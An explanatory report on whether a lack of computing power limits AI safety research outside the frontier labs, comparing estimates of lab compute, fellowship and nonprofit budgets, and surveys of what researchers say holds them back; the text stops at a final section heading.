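# Is a shortage of computing power the main limit on AI safety research outside the frontier labs?

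## What would it mean for compute to be the binding constraint?

AI safety research is the study of how AI systems could cause serious harm, through misuse or by acting against their developers' intentions, and of ways to prevent it. Much of it takes place inside the frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. External safety researchers work in nonprofits such as Redwood Research and METR, in universities, in government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, or on their own. Few of them have nearly as much computing power as the labs, and people in the field disagree about how much this holds them back.

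AI safety research outside the frontier labs needs several inputs. Researchers design and run the experiments, and more experienced researchers act as mentors, steering newcomers towards worthwhile questions and catching their mistakes. Compute is processing capacity for training, running or studying AI models, either as rented chips or as paid calls to a model that a company hosts. Model access is permission to use or study a model, sometimes including its internal workings or a version with fewer safeguards. It does not include the money to run the model. A project also needs an idea that justifies the effort, and money, which pays for most of the other inputs. Providing that money takes grantmaker capacity, the staff time that funders have for finding, assessing and creating projects.

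The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, states the argument for compute plainly in *Compute Cluster*, the page where it offers safety researchers free use of its chips. It argues that useful safety research often requires cutting-edge models, which are expensive and cumbersome to run, so many researchers outside industry cannot pursue advanced safety work. On this view, the field already has able people with good ideas who lack the computing power they need.

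Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, sees a shortage of people instead. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it says that there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that staff time is the main limit on its own impact. Yet it also encourages its grantees to consider larger compute budgets. Both sides think compute is useful, but they disagree about how it ranks against the other things money can buy.

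### Measuring compute

A GPU-hour is one hour's use of one graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that most AI models run on. The cluster that CAIS lends out has ten servers with eight Nvidia A100 GPUs each, so its 80 GPUs can supply about 700,000 GPU-hours a year. An experiment that needs 5,000 GPU-hours would occupy one server for 26 days, or the whole cluster for a little over two and a half days.

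An hour on a new chip accomplishes more than an hour on an old one, so analysts compare fleets of different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match them. *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them come to 2.3 million H100e. By Nvidia's specifications, an A100 performs a little under a third as many as an H100, so the 80 A100s at CAIS come to around 25 H100e. The H100 became the standard unit because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, where the group also cautions that real performance can differ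 from specifications on paper.

Many safety researchers use models that run on a company's servers and never rent chips themselves. They pay according to how much text they send and receive, and they don't see how much computing the company's chips did, so the dollar is the natural unit for paid model calls.

Whether academia and industry appear to differ in compute use can depend on the unit of measurement. For *Resource Democratization*, Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024) surveyed more than 500 AI researchers in the United States about the most compute-intensive project each had worked on in the past five years. Academics reported spending significantly less on compute than industry researchers did, but the two groups reported similar numbers of GPU-hours. Gelles and colleagues trust the GPU-hours more, because universities often own their machines, so an academic may put the cost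 at zero, and because cloud companies give academics discounts. They concede that academics may be using cheaper and slower chips, which would show up in H100e but not in GPU-hours.

### A gap, a wish and a constraint

People who say that outside researchers are short of compute may mean that these researchers have less of it than the labs, that they would like more, or that spending money on compute would raise their output more than spending the same amount on anything else. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for the others.

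Outsiders have less compute than the labs, but we can't tell from this gap what either side would do with more. The gap with OpenAI is as large for a theorist who proves results with pen and paper as for anyone else, yet the theorist may have no use for more chips.

Researchers outside the frontier labs would probably want more compute even if it weren't their main constraint, because demand for a free good is nearly always high. *Alignment researchers, how useful is extra compute for you?*, an online appeal, asked academic and independent researchers to fill in a form so that its author could judge the demand for a shared cluster. Answers to such a form can help decide how big a cluster should be, but they can't settle whether the same money would have done more as a salary.

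An input is a binding constraint if more of it, with the other inputs held fixed, would raise output. An input can be scarce, and its users can have good reason to complain, without meeting this test. A funder needs a stricter test, because several inputs may each raise output a little, and the funder has to know which would raise it most for the next dollar.

A survey that asks only whether researchers have revised projects for lack of compute can make compute look like their first priority for extra money, even when it isn't. In a 2022 survey by Gelles and colleagues, 76% of respondents had at least sometimes revised a project for this reason over the previous two years. But only about a fifth said they would buy compute first if their project's budget doubled, while about half would hire researchers or engineers. The survey covered AI researchers of all kinds, and probably few of them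 were safety specialists.

### A fixed recipe

The idea of a binding constraint is clearest where inputs combine in fixed proportions. Suppose that every project needs half a researcher-year, a tenth of a mentor-year and 5,000 GPU-hours. A group has 10 researchers, 1 mentor and 60,000 GPU-hours for the year. The number of projects it can finish is the smallest of three quotients:

projects = min(researchers ÷ 0.5, mentors ÷ 0.1, GPU-hours ÷ 5,000)

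The researchers could staff 20 projects, the mentor could guide 10, and the compute would be enough for 12. The group finishes 10, so mentoring is the binding constraint. Half of the researchers' time and 10,000 GPU-hours go unused.

| Change to the group | Researchers allow | Mentors allow | Compute allows | Projects finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| Compute doubled | 20 | 10 | 24 | 10 |
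| Second mentor | 20 | 20 | 12 | 12 |
| Second mentor and compute doubled | 20 | 20 | 24 | 20 |

Doubling the compute alone adds no projects. Adding only a second mentor raises the total to 12, at which point compute becomes the binding constraint and most of the new mentor's time goes unused. Doing both adds ten projects, compared with two from the separate effects combined. A funder who tried only one of these changes could therefore wrongly conclude that compute does not matter or that more mentors are not worth hiring. Which input is binding depends on how much the group has of the others, and a single hire can change it.

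Whether compute is the group's binding constraint doesn't depend on how much more compute the labs have. If a frontier lab had a hundred times the group's compute, that ratio would stay the same when the second mentor arrived, even though the group would go from having spare compute to being limited by it.

### When one input can replace another

Real research has no fixed recipe. A team short of chips can test its idea on a smaller model, stop unpromising runs early, or spend another week on the design of an experiment before running it. A team short of mentors can try ten variants of an experiment where an experienced researcher would have known which two to try. Economists call this substitution, and they often describe it with the constant-elasticity-of-substitution production function. With C for compute, L for the labour of researchers and mentors, and Y for research output, it reads:

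Y = [αC^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters relative to labour. The parameter ρ sets how easily one can replace the other. At ρ = 1 they are perfect substitutes, so enough of either makes up for having none of the other. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, the function approaches the fixed recipe. Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which is the percentage change in the ratio of the two inputs when their relative price changes by one per cent.

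If ρ is negative, the inputs are complements, and increasing one while the other stays fixed raises output only towards a ceiling. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies the function to AI capabilities research and cites an estimated elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. If that value held for a safety group, and the two inputs started equal and had equal weights, doubling the group's compute without adding staff would raise its output by about 38%. Ten times the compute would multiply output by about 2.4, and no amount of compute could multiply it by more than about 5.7.

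Those figures are uncertain. Forethought, a research organisation, reports economists' estimates of ρ ranging from −1.2 to −0.15, but argues that the true value for AI research probably lies between −0.2 and zero, where the ceiling is much higher or absent. One reason is that an organisation cannot make good use of a sudden large increase in one input in the short run, but over a longer period it finds new ways of working that suit what it has. Another is that there may be several routes to the same result, so researchers can take whichever needs least of the scarce input. Forethought is asking what happens to the labs when AI labour becomes abundant and chips do not, which is close to the reverse of the outsiders' problem, but both reasons apply to outsiders too. For example, a group given a large cluster in January might do little with it by June and a good deal by the following year.

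A shortage is also harder to see once researchers have adapted to it. Those who have been short of compute for years will have chosen questions they can answer with a few chips. They may truthfully report that compute seldom delays their projects, but CAIS is referring to the projects they never start.

Once inputs can replace one another, "the" binding constraint loses its sharp meaning, since more of almost any input raises output somewhat. What remains is a comparison of marginal returns, the extra research that one more dollar produces when a group spends it on a given input. Divide the extra output from one more unit of compute by the price of that unit, do the same for labour, and buy whichever gives the larger number. If both inputs come in units of one dollar's worth, the function above gives a simple rule. The next dollar should go to compute when

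[α/(1 − α)] × (L/C)^(1 − ρ) > 1

Suppose a group spends four dollars on people for every dollar on compute, again with ρ at −0.4. If the two inputs have equal weight, the left-hand side is about 7, so another dollar of compute produces about seven times as much research as another dollar of salary. If the weight on compute is only 0.1, as it might be for a group that does mostly conceptual work, the left-hand side is about 0.8, and the next dollar should go to people. The budget is the same in both cases, so one has to know what kind of research the group does to tell which case applies.

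### Why money complicates the claim

Compute is for sale. Epoch AI reports that even Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent their capacity from cloud companies, and its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* (2026) estimates that the five best-resourced developers together probably used under half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. An outside group that wants a few hundred chips is a tiny buyer in a very large market. If it lacks them, the most likely reason is that it lacks money, which it could also have spent on other things. A group that says it is short of compute may therefore mean only that it is short of money and would spend any extra on compute.

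Mentors are harder to hire. They need years of research experience, and people who have it can often choose among several employers, including the labs. The price in the marginal-return test therefore has to be the full cost of obtaining one more mentor-year, including the months of searching and the higher salary. This can reverse the lesson of the fixed recipe, because compute may be the better purchase this year even for a group limited by mentoring, if no suitable mentor is available to hire.

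A group can also have money but not permission to spend it on compute. Grants often come with budgets, and a researcher who expects a funder to balk at a large cloud bill will leave it out of the application. Coefficient Giving's encouragement to budget more for compute makes most sense if some of its grantees had been asking for too little.

Some support has the opposite restriction. *Nvidia commits $250M of compute to UK AI safety research* (Dina, 2026) reported that the chipmaker had pledged $50 million a year for five years as access to compute through its own cloud partners, with no cash and, at the time of the announcement, no contracts. A British group cannot spend its share on a mentor's salary. If it resembles the example group before the second mentor arrived, extra GPU-hours are worth nothing to it, whatever value Nvidia puts on them.

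Model access may not be for sale at all. *Model access for third parties*, a mid-2026 essay, observed that in late June the labs' most powerful internal models were unavailable to the public at any price. It also argued that philanthropy could probably cover the cost if the labs sold their best models to outsiders without a markup. A researcher who has been refused access may describe the problem as a lack of compute, but a bigger compute budget would not solve it.

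Finally, cash depends on someone deciding to grant it. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 recruitment post for Coefficient Giving, drew the objection that at least five well-known organisations could put another $10 million to good use. A reply from the funder's side accepted that a group may perform well and still have a funding gap. The group might fail the marginal-return test because its extra spending would do some good, but less than the funder could achieve elsewhere. Or its request might be in a queue that no one has time to read, in which case its compute budget may be empty because grantmakers are short of time.

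## How large is the compute gap between outside researchers and frontier labs?

A larger gap would cost a funder more to narrow. Frontier labs rarely disclose which chips they use, so their compute has to be estimated. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the total compute that each of five American developers was using at the end of 2025 for research, training and inference (running finished models to answer users).

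| Developer | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Meta Superintelligence Labs is the Meta division that builds the company's frontier models, and SpaceXAI is the former xAI, now part of SpaceX. Epoch AI calculates the intervals by giving each uncertain quantity a range of plausible values, drawing from those ranges many times, and keeping the middle 90% of the results. The intervals for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either company may have had more compute.

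### How Epoch AI made the estimates

OpenAI is the only one of the five to have disclosed its capacity over time. It reported 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. In its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Epoch AI estimates the number of chips from these figures. It assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix that Nvidia was selling shortly before, then divides the added power by the amount that each kind of chip draws, including the chip's share of the power used by its server and other computing equipment.

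On that basis, an H100 draws about 1,450 watts, so a megawatt runs around 690 of them. A GB200, from Nvidia's next generation, draws about 2,090 watts but performs 2.53 times as many operations, so a megawatt of GB200s provides as much computing power as roughly 1,210 H100s. This is why OpenAI's computing capacity grew faster than its electricity use.

OpenAI may have rounded its power figures by up to 50 megawatts. Epoch AI also allows a 10% chance that the figures include cooling and other building loads, which would mean fewer chips. To check its estimate, Epoch AI made a second one from OpenAI's reported cloud spending, $16.3 billion in 2025, and the going price of a GPU-hour. This gives 1.64 million H100e, within about 6% of the estimate from power. The two estimates for the end of 2024 are further apart, at 506,000 H100e from spending and 384,000 from power.

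The evidence on Anthropic is weaker. The figure for its power, 1.4 gigawatts, comes from a memo that its competitor OpenAI wrote for OpenAI's own investors, so Epoch AI uses a range of about 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. Epoch AI assumes that about half of this power ran Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which deliver less computing per watt than Nvidia's newest, and estimates 865 H100e per megawatt for the whole fleet. Multiplying by 1,377 megawatts, the middle of the power range, gives 1.19 million H100e.

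Data centres offer a partial check on that number. Epoch AI estimates that one Amazon campus in Indiana, which press reports describe as built for Anthropic, held 470,000 H100e at the end of 2025. A site in Mississippi, with about 200,000 H100e, probably served Anthropic too, and the company also rented Nvidia and Google chips elsewhere. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025, 42% as much as OpenAI. That is hard to reconcile with the memo, which put Anthropic's power at about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added most of its chips late in the year, or paid less for them.

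Compute at Google DeepMind and Meta's lab is hard to estimate because their parent companies own the chips and share them out. Google had perhaps 3.4 million H100e in operation, and Epoch AI thinks DeepMind used about 46% of them, though anything from a third to two-thirds is plausible. Epoch assigns Meta's lab about half of Meta's chips and calls this share "pretty rough". The estimate for SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because most of its compute was in two Memphis data centres that analysts know well.

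### Spending in 2026

These estimates are nearly a year old, and the labs have grown quickly since. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that Anthropic had spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, a rate of close to $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold annually and OpenAI's about threefold. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Epoch AI expected the labs' capacity in H100e to roughly quadruple during the year. If OpenAI's capacity grew that much, it is now approaching 7 million H100e.

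Part of Anthropic's increase reflects higher prices. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the amended filing for Anthropic's planned public share sale. Short-term commitments accounted for $5.0 billion of its compute costs in the third quarter, and Anthropic says this compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute bought under multi-year contracts. It is trying to move to cheaper long-term capacity. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion of spending, most of it on compute and infrastructure.

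A small research group on a one-year grant can't sign a multi-year contract, so it also pays short-term prices. The labs' demand has probably raised those prices. In May 2026, Epoch AI named Anthropic and OpenAI as the most likely cause of a rise of about 30% in the price of a GPU-hour that year. A $100,000 grant buys 50,000 GPU-hours at $2 each but only about 38,000 at $2.60, so the gap can widen even if a group's budget stays the same.

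### Compute for research and compute for customers

Each lab uses a large part of its compute to serve customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used roughly half of its compute in 2025 for research and development (R&D), which includes training, and half for inference. The R&D share was larger in 2024.

OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, which first appeared in Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, allow a rough check. According to TechSpot, $10.59 billion of OpenAI's R&D spending went to Microsoft, one of its main cloud suppliers, while its cost of revenue, which includes the cost of serving users, was $7.5 billion. If both sums were entirely for compute, R&D would account for 59% of the total. Both may include other expenses, and OpenAI also rents chips from other companies, but the accounts suggest that half is a fair estimate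 of R&D's share of compute spending, and perhaps a little low.

Anthropic leans further towards research. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that the company spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference, a split of about 60 to 40. Its compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reported that most of this went to R&D and less than a third to serving customers. The share spent on serving customers therefore seems to have fallen, even though Anthropic's sales rose steeply.

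No such split is available for Google DeepMind. Epoch AI infers from Alphabet's spending on shared AI research that DeepMind was using roughly a million H100e for R&D at the end of 2025, but treats this as weak evidence.

Outside safety researchers use some of the compute that serves customers when they pay for calls to a hosted model. They cannot get access this way to the R&D half, which the labs use to train models and run their own experiments.

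Little of that half appears to go to the enormous training runs that no outside safety group would want to copy. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimates that of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024, only about $500 million paid for the final runs that produced released models. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data generation, basic research and other development work. Outsiders run experiments too, so leaving out the final runs would shrink the gap by only about a tenth.

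The same analysis covers two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which spent $141 million and $216 million on R&D compute over about a year each. OpenAI's 2024 budget was 35 times as large as MiniMax's and 23 times as large as Z.ai's, yet both companies trained and released their own large models. Epoch AI suggests that a company behind the frontier can skip some costly experiments by learning what worked for the leaders, though only MiniMax's figures clearly fit that explanation. A lab's lead in results may therefore be smaller than its lead in compute suggests, at least where others can learn from its work.

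### What the labs' safety teams receive

The labs use most of their R&D compute to make models more capable, and a safety team gets only part of the total. The best-known figure for a safety team's share is from July 2023, when OpenAI pledged its new Superalignment team 20% of the compute the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team's job was to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves.

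Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI disbanded it the same month, less than a year after forming it. *Fortune* then reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never come close to receiving 20% and that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests for GPUs.

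Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge, the promised compute would now be a small share of its total, because the pledge covered a fifth of what OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using 103,000 H100e at the end of that year. A fifth of this is about 20,600 H100e, or 1.2% of OpenAI's total two years later and 2.4% of the half used for research. The true figure could be larger, since "secured" may have included chips on order, or smaller, if OpenAI meant to spread a fixed quantity of computing over the pledge's four years.

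Neither Epoch AI's estimates nor the press accounts of the companies' finances give a current figure for the compute used by any lab's safety team. Such a figure would also depend on what the lab counted as safety research, since a training run that makes a model more honest may count as safety research, product development or both. Any comparison with a lab's safety team therefore has to be based on an assumed share of the lab's compute.

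### From 70,000 to a few hundred

Dividing OpenAI's estimated total by the 25 H100e of the CAIS cluster gives the largest of the ratios:

1,743,000 ÷ 25 ≈ 70,000

Epoch AI's 90% interval for OpenAI turns this into a range of about 50,000 to 87,000. Taking only the half that goes to research gives:

871,500 ÷ 25 ≈ 35,000

The same steps for Anthropic give about 48,000 for total compute and, if 60% goes to R&D, about 29,000 for research compute. Counting only safety compute instead of all research compute changes the ratio far more than the uncertainty about chips does, as the table shows for OpenAI. The 1% and 10% safety shares are assumptions chosen to show this effect.

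| OpenAI compute compared | H100e | Multiple of the CAIS cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, end of 2025 | 1,743,000 | 70,000 |
| Research half | 871,500 | 35,000 |
| Safety, at 10% of the research half | 87,150 | 3,500 |
| A fifth of the end-2023 fleet, as in the pledge | 20,600 | 820 |
| Safety, at 1% of the research half | 8,715 | 350 |

The figure for outside researchers also depends on what is counted. The CAIS cluster is one shared facility, and outside researchers also rent chips, use university machines and pay for model calls. Nvidia has pledged $50 million a year to British safety research. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, which is within the $1.50 to $3.00 range that Epoch AI uses, that would keep about 2,300 H100s running all year. This is about 90 times the CAIS cluster, and would reduce the ratio to OpenAI's research half from 35,000 to about 380.

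The gap is also large in dollars. At its rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spends about $4.5 million an hour on compute and infrastructure. A nonprofit's annual compute budget of $1 million would cover about 13 minutes of that spending. The gap in computing power may be even larger, because the largest developers pay less per unit. Epoch AI estimates that an H100e-hour costs Google DeepMind less than a dollar, because the lab mostly uses Google's own chips and doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin.

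### Compute per researcher

The ratios above compare organisations of very different sizes. A better test of whether a shortage of compute holds back outside safety research would compare the compute available to an outside researcher with that available to someone doing similar work on a lab's safety team. Labs see compute per researcher as important in recruiting. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, promised that Meta's lab would have "by far the greatest compute per researcher". But without figures for headcount and the share of compute that goes to safety, outsiders can only work through examples.

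If 2,000 people shared OpenAI's research compute at the end of 2025, the average was about 436 H100e per person. With 1,000 people it would be 872, and with 4,000 it would be 218. These averages include the people who develop the company's main models and probably run some of the largest experiments.

Fellowships give some idea of how much compute individual researchers outside the labs have. MATS, which pairs newcomers to safety research with experienced mentors, has offered its fellows about $12,000 each for compute. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, this buys 4,800 GPU-hours, roughly enough for one project of the size used in the fixed-recipe example, or for running a little over two H100s throughout a three-month fellowship. Anthropic's fellowship, which pays people outside the company to do safety research mentored by its staff, has offered about $15,000 a month for compute, enough to keep about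 eight H100s running. The average OpenAI researcher in the first example would have around 50 times as much compute as an Anthropic fellow and around 200 times as much as a MATS fellow.

The gap may be much smaller if outside researchers are compared with a lab's safety team. If a team of 100 people received 1% of OpenAI's research compute, each member would have about 87 H100e, which is about 11 times an Anthropic fellow's allowance and 40 times a MATS fellow's. Those multiples would be about 106 and 400 if the team received 10%, and about 2 and 8 if it received 0.2%. Doubling the team's size would halve all of them. The per-person gap could be anywhere from a factor of two to several hundred, and uncertainty about how many chips OpenAI has contributes little to that range.

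Under the same assumptions, a nonprofit with 20 researchers and $1 million a year for compute can give each researcher 20,000 GPU-hours a year. That is equivalent to about 2.3 H100s running all year, or about as much as a MATS fellow has. Giving each researcher an Anthropic fellow's allowance would cost $3.6 million a year. Giving each one 87 H100e, as in the hypothetical lab team, would cost about $38 million a year, probably several times the nonprofit's entire payroll.

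Averages also don't show how unevenly researchers use chips over time. Someone with an average of 87 H100e over a year could use about 2,300 for two weeks and none for the rest of the year. An Anthropic fellow's allowance, saved up in the same way, would cover about 210 for two weeks. An outside researcher may therefore have enough compute for small experiments but not for a single large one. However, Gelles and colleagues found that academics and industry researchers reported similar GPU-hours, which suggests that the gap between projects is far smaller than the gap between organisations, though frontier labs may be very different from industry in general.

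Any per-person figure from 2025 may also be badly out of date, because lab researchers now use a lot of compute through AI agents that write and run code for them. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. Outside researchers would have to pay those prices to keep pace, and at that growth rate they would need eight times their January budget by April.

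## What do researchers themselves say limits their work?

Chip counts can't show whether outside researchers would do better work with more compute, so some analysts have asked researchers directly. The most thorough attempt was a survey from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Gelles and colleagues, who presented it in 2024 at AAAI, a major AI conference, concluded that a lack of people or data held most researchers back more than a lack of compute. At the time of the survey, American policymakers were considering $2.25 billion for a National AI Research Resource, a plan that Gelles and colleagues describe as a bet that access to compute is paramount.

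### The Georgetown survey

Gelles and colleagues collected email addresses for 27,172 people who had published in 20 leading AI journals and conferences between 2016 and 2021 while at an American institution. Most were academics, so the team added 3,894 people in industry found through LinkedIn. They sent the survey mainly in June 2022 and received 410 complete and 123 partial responses. Of the people who finished it, 67% worked in academia, 29% in industry and 3% in government.

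Respondents first picked the project from the past five years that had contributed most to their field. Ninety per cent rated "specialized knowledge, talent, or skills" as very or extremely important to its success, while 52% said the same of large amounts of compute and 51% of unique data. This doesn't tell a funder much, because hardly any research succeeds without skill, and a team can rate skill as essential while having plenty of it.

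The question about a doubled budget is more useful because respondents had to choose, and it comes closer than any other question to the marginal-return test. Of the respondents, 52% would first hire people, a fifth would first buy compute, and about another fifth would first collect or clean data. Still, a first choice doesn't show how the rest of the money would be spent. A hire is a single large expense, while compute can be bought in any quantity, so a respondent who wanted both might well hire first and spend the rest on compute.

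Gelles and colleagues also asked how often, over the previous two years, respondents had rejected, revised or abandoned projects for lack of compute, data or available researchers. Respondents rejected and abandoned projects more often for lack of data or researchers than for lack of compute, and 43% had never rejected one for lack of compute. Lack of compute had led 76% to revise projects at least sometimes. Lack of data was again the most common reason for revisions, and there was no statistically significant difference between lack of compute and lack of researchers (p = 0.773).

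This pattern makes sense if compute is easier to do without than the other inputs. A team short of chips can shrink its experiment, whereas a team with no data, or nobody free to do the work, has to stop. Compute shortages would then usually weaken experiments rather than cancel them. But a respondent who tested a slightly smaller model and one who gave up the main experiment would both count as having revised a project.

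When asked about the field as a whole, 59% of respondents strongly agreed that compute had driven progress over the past decade, but only 40% expected it to do so over the next. For better algorithms, the share rose from 31% for the past decade to 53% for the next. The frontier labs have since invested heavily in compute.

### Who worries most about compute

In a survey reported by CSET, academics were more likely than industry researchers to say that their need for compute had grown faster than their access to it over the previous two years. But they were not significantly more worried that a lack of compute would keep them from contributing to AI over the next decade. Most academics also did not name compute as a major factor that could make them leave for industry, according to CSET's longer report on the survey.

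Heavy users of compute worried about it more than light users did, in both universities and companies, and the heaviest academic users worried most. Heavy users also changed their plans more often because they lacked compute and, according to CSET, were more likely to make it their first priority if given a larger budget. Gelles and colleagues suggest that people who like large experiments choose fields that need them, and then reach the limits of their machines. If so, compute offered to everyone might go mainly to those who already use a lot.

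A safety group that trains or studies large language models may be more like these heavy users than like the average respondent. Gelles and colleagues name language modellers as one group that may have distinctive needs, but they surveyed too few to draw firm conclusions.

Respondents would spend their own budgets on staff first, but they wanted compute from the government much more than staff. When asked which government resources would be useful to them, 325 picked grants, 268 compute, 238 data and 148 technical staff. Gelles and colleagues think respondents may have pictured the technical staff as outsiders they had not vetted. Researchers seem to want to choose the people they work with, which is one reason many preferred a grant to help in kind.

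### Surveys that asked only about compute

Other surveys asked researchers about compute without comparing it with people or data. In July 2021, Lee, Puerto and colleagues surveyed 312 people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. They published the results in 2023 as *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research*. In the previous year, 57.4% of respondents had been unable to run an experiment important to one of their projects for lack of compute, while 36.2% had not had this problem. About a third often or always felt that the field would have valued their work more if they had had more compute.

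These results are compatible with the Georgetown ones, because Lee and colleagues didn't ask about engineers. Researchers who lacked chips for some experiments may have lacked engineers more often.

Of the 229 respondents who said how many GPUs they had access to, 62% had fewer than eight, while 15 people had more than 100 each and together accounted for 85.6% of the total. But those with few GPUs did not always feel short of them. Researchers at small companies were among those with the fewest, yet they reported the least trouble running their experiments.

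*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports a more recent survey of academic hardware, conducted in April 2024 with 50 researchers at 35 institutions, most of them doctoral students. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and those with more access could use four for weeks, or eight to sixteen for days. About 85% had no budget for cloud compute. Universities tend to buy machines instead because it is cheaper. A server with eight A100s cost less than $200,000 to own, compared with about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon's cloud for five years.

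Four A100s are equivalent to about 1.25 H100s, and many respondents had chips slower than A100s. So a MATS fellow, who can afford about two H100s, may have more compute than a typical academic in this survey.

Two-thirds of respondents rated their satisfaction with GPU access at three out of five or lower. A three meant "I can run many but not all experiments that I wish to", so most of these academics wanted to run experiments that they could not, though a researcher who had given up only one minor experiment could also have chosen that answer. Some complaints were about how universities ran their clusters. One respondent sometimes waited two or three days for a GPU, and 41% said their institution's cluster did not support running one job across several machines, which limits the size of model they can train.

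Khandelwal and colleagues then measured what such hardware can do. They took Pythia-1B, an open language model with a billion parameters that its developers had trained on 64 GPUs for three days, or 192 GPU-days. With default settings, four A100s would need 41 days to repeat the training. The team tried many combinations of faster software and memory-saving methods, and the best cut this to 18 days, or 72 GPU-days. Better engineering cut the compute needed by more than half, so some academics who think they need more chips may need an engineer instead. But larger models remain hard to train even with these methods, since a version with 6.9 billion parameters would take 170 days on the same four chips.

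People still rely on this small survey. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, November 2026), an article for an association of computing researchers, cites the survey's figures on GPUs and cloud budgets and proposes new surveys of the field.

### Do the results apply to safety researchers?

The Georgetown team had 31,066 people to draw on. If it invited them all, its 533 replies represent a response rate of about 1.7%, and those who replied may have felt differently about compute from those who didn't. As a check, the team gathered another 47 responses through professional networks and found that adding them changed none of its main results, according to *Compute Survey 2022*, CSET's public archive of the survey's materials. However, 47 responses were too few to change much. Even if all 47 respondents had made compute their first priority for a doubled budget, the share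 doing so would have risen from about 20% to no more than 28%, still well behind hiring.

The sample in Khandelwal and colleagues is even weaker. They recruited by word of mouth, on Twitter and in academic chat groups, and people annoyed with their university's cluster had more reason to answer. Even with a random sample of 50, the margin of error on the two-thirds who were dissatisfied would be about plus or minus 13 percentage points.

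A more serious problem is that the Georgetown survey went out five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers nearly 35,000 papers accepted at eight leading AI conferences. Foundation models, such as the language models behind chatbots, are large models that others adapt to many uses. The share of papers about them rose from 2% in 2022 to 10% in 2023 and 35% in 2024. Few of the Georgetown respondents can have been working on the systems that most safety researchers now study. Musser, lead author on the think tank's longer report, argued in *The Hill* that policy should respond to AI as a whole, not just to "a few important but anomalous language models". That was a fair description of the field in 2022, but language models have since become one of its main subjects.

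A new survey would not necessarily put compute first. Hao and colleagues found that the median accepted paper on foundation models used four GPUs, and that the usual number stayed between one and eight from 2022 to 2024. The mean was 46 because a few projects used enormous numbers. Authors in industry did not use significantly more than authors in academia. The one clear exception was pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from general data. These counts are probably too low, since 65 of 140 authors said they had used more GPUs than their paper stated, often on experiments they left out. Even so, most published research on large models seems to need only modest hardware.

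None of these surveys reports results for safety researchers separately. The largest groups in the Georgetown sample worked on computer vision and language, followed by reinforcement learning and robotics. A vision researcher testing a new method can often choose a model that fits the available chips, but a safety researcher studying whether the newest chatbots mislead their users has to use those chatbots or something close to them. Much of that work runs on paid calls to a company's servers, which a count of GPUs leaves out.

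Universities also pay for compute differently from nonprofits. In the Georgetown survey, 82% of academics used machines on their own institution's premises, and 46% used only those. The project's budget may exclude much of the cost of that hardware, so it is natural to spend extra project money on people. A safety nonprofit usually has to pay for both hardware and people out of the same grants, so its staff might answer the doubled-budget question differently even if they did the same research.

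### Projects chosen to fit the chips

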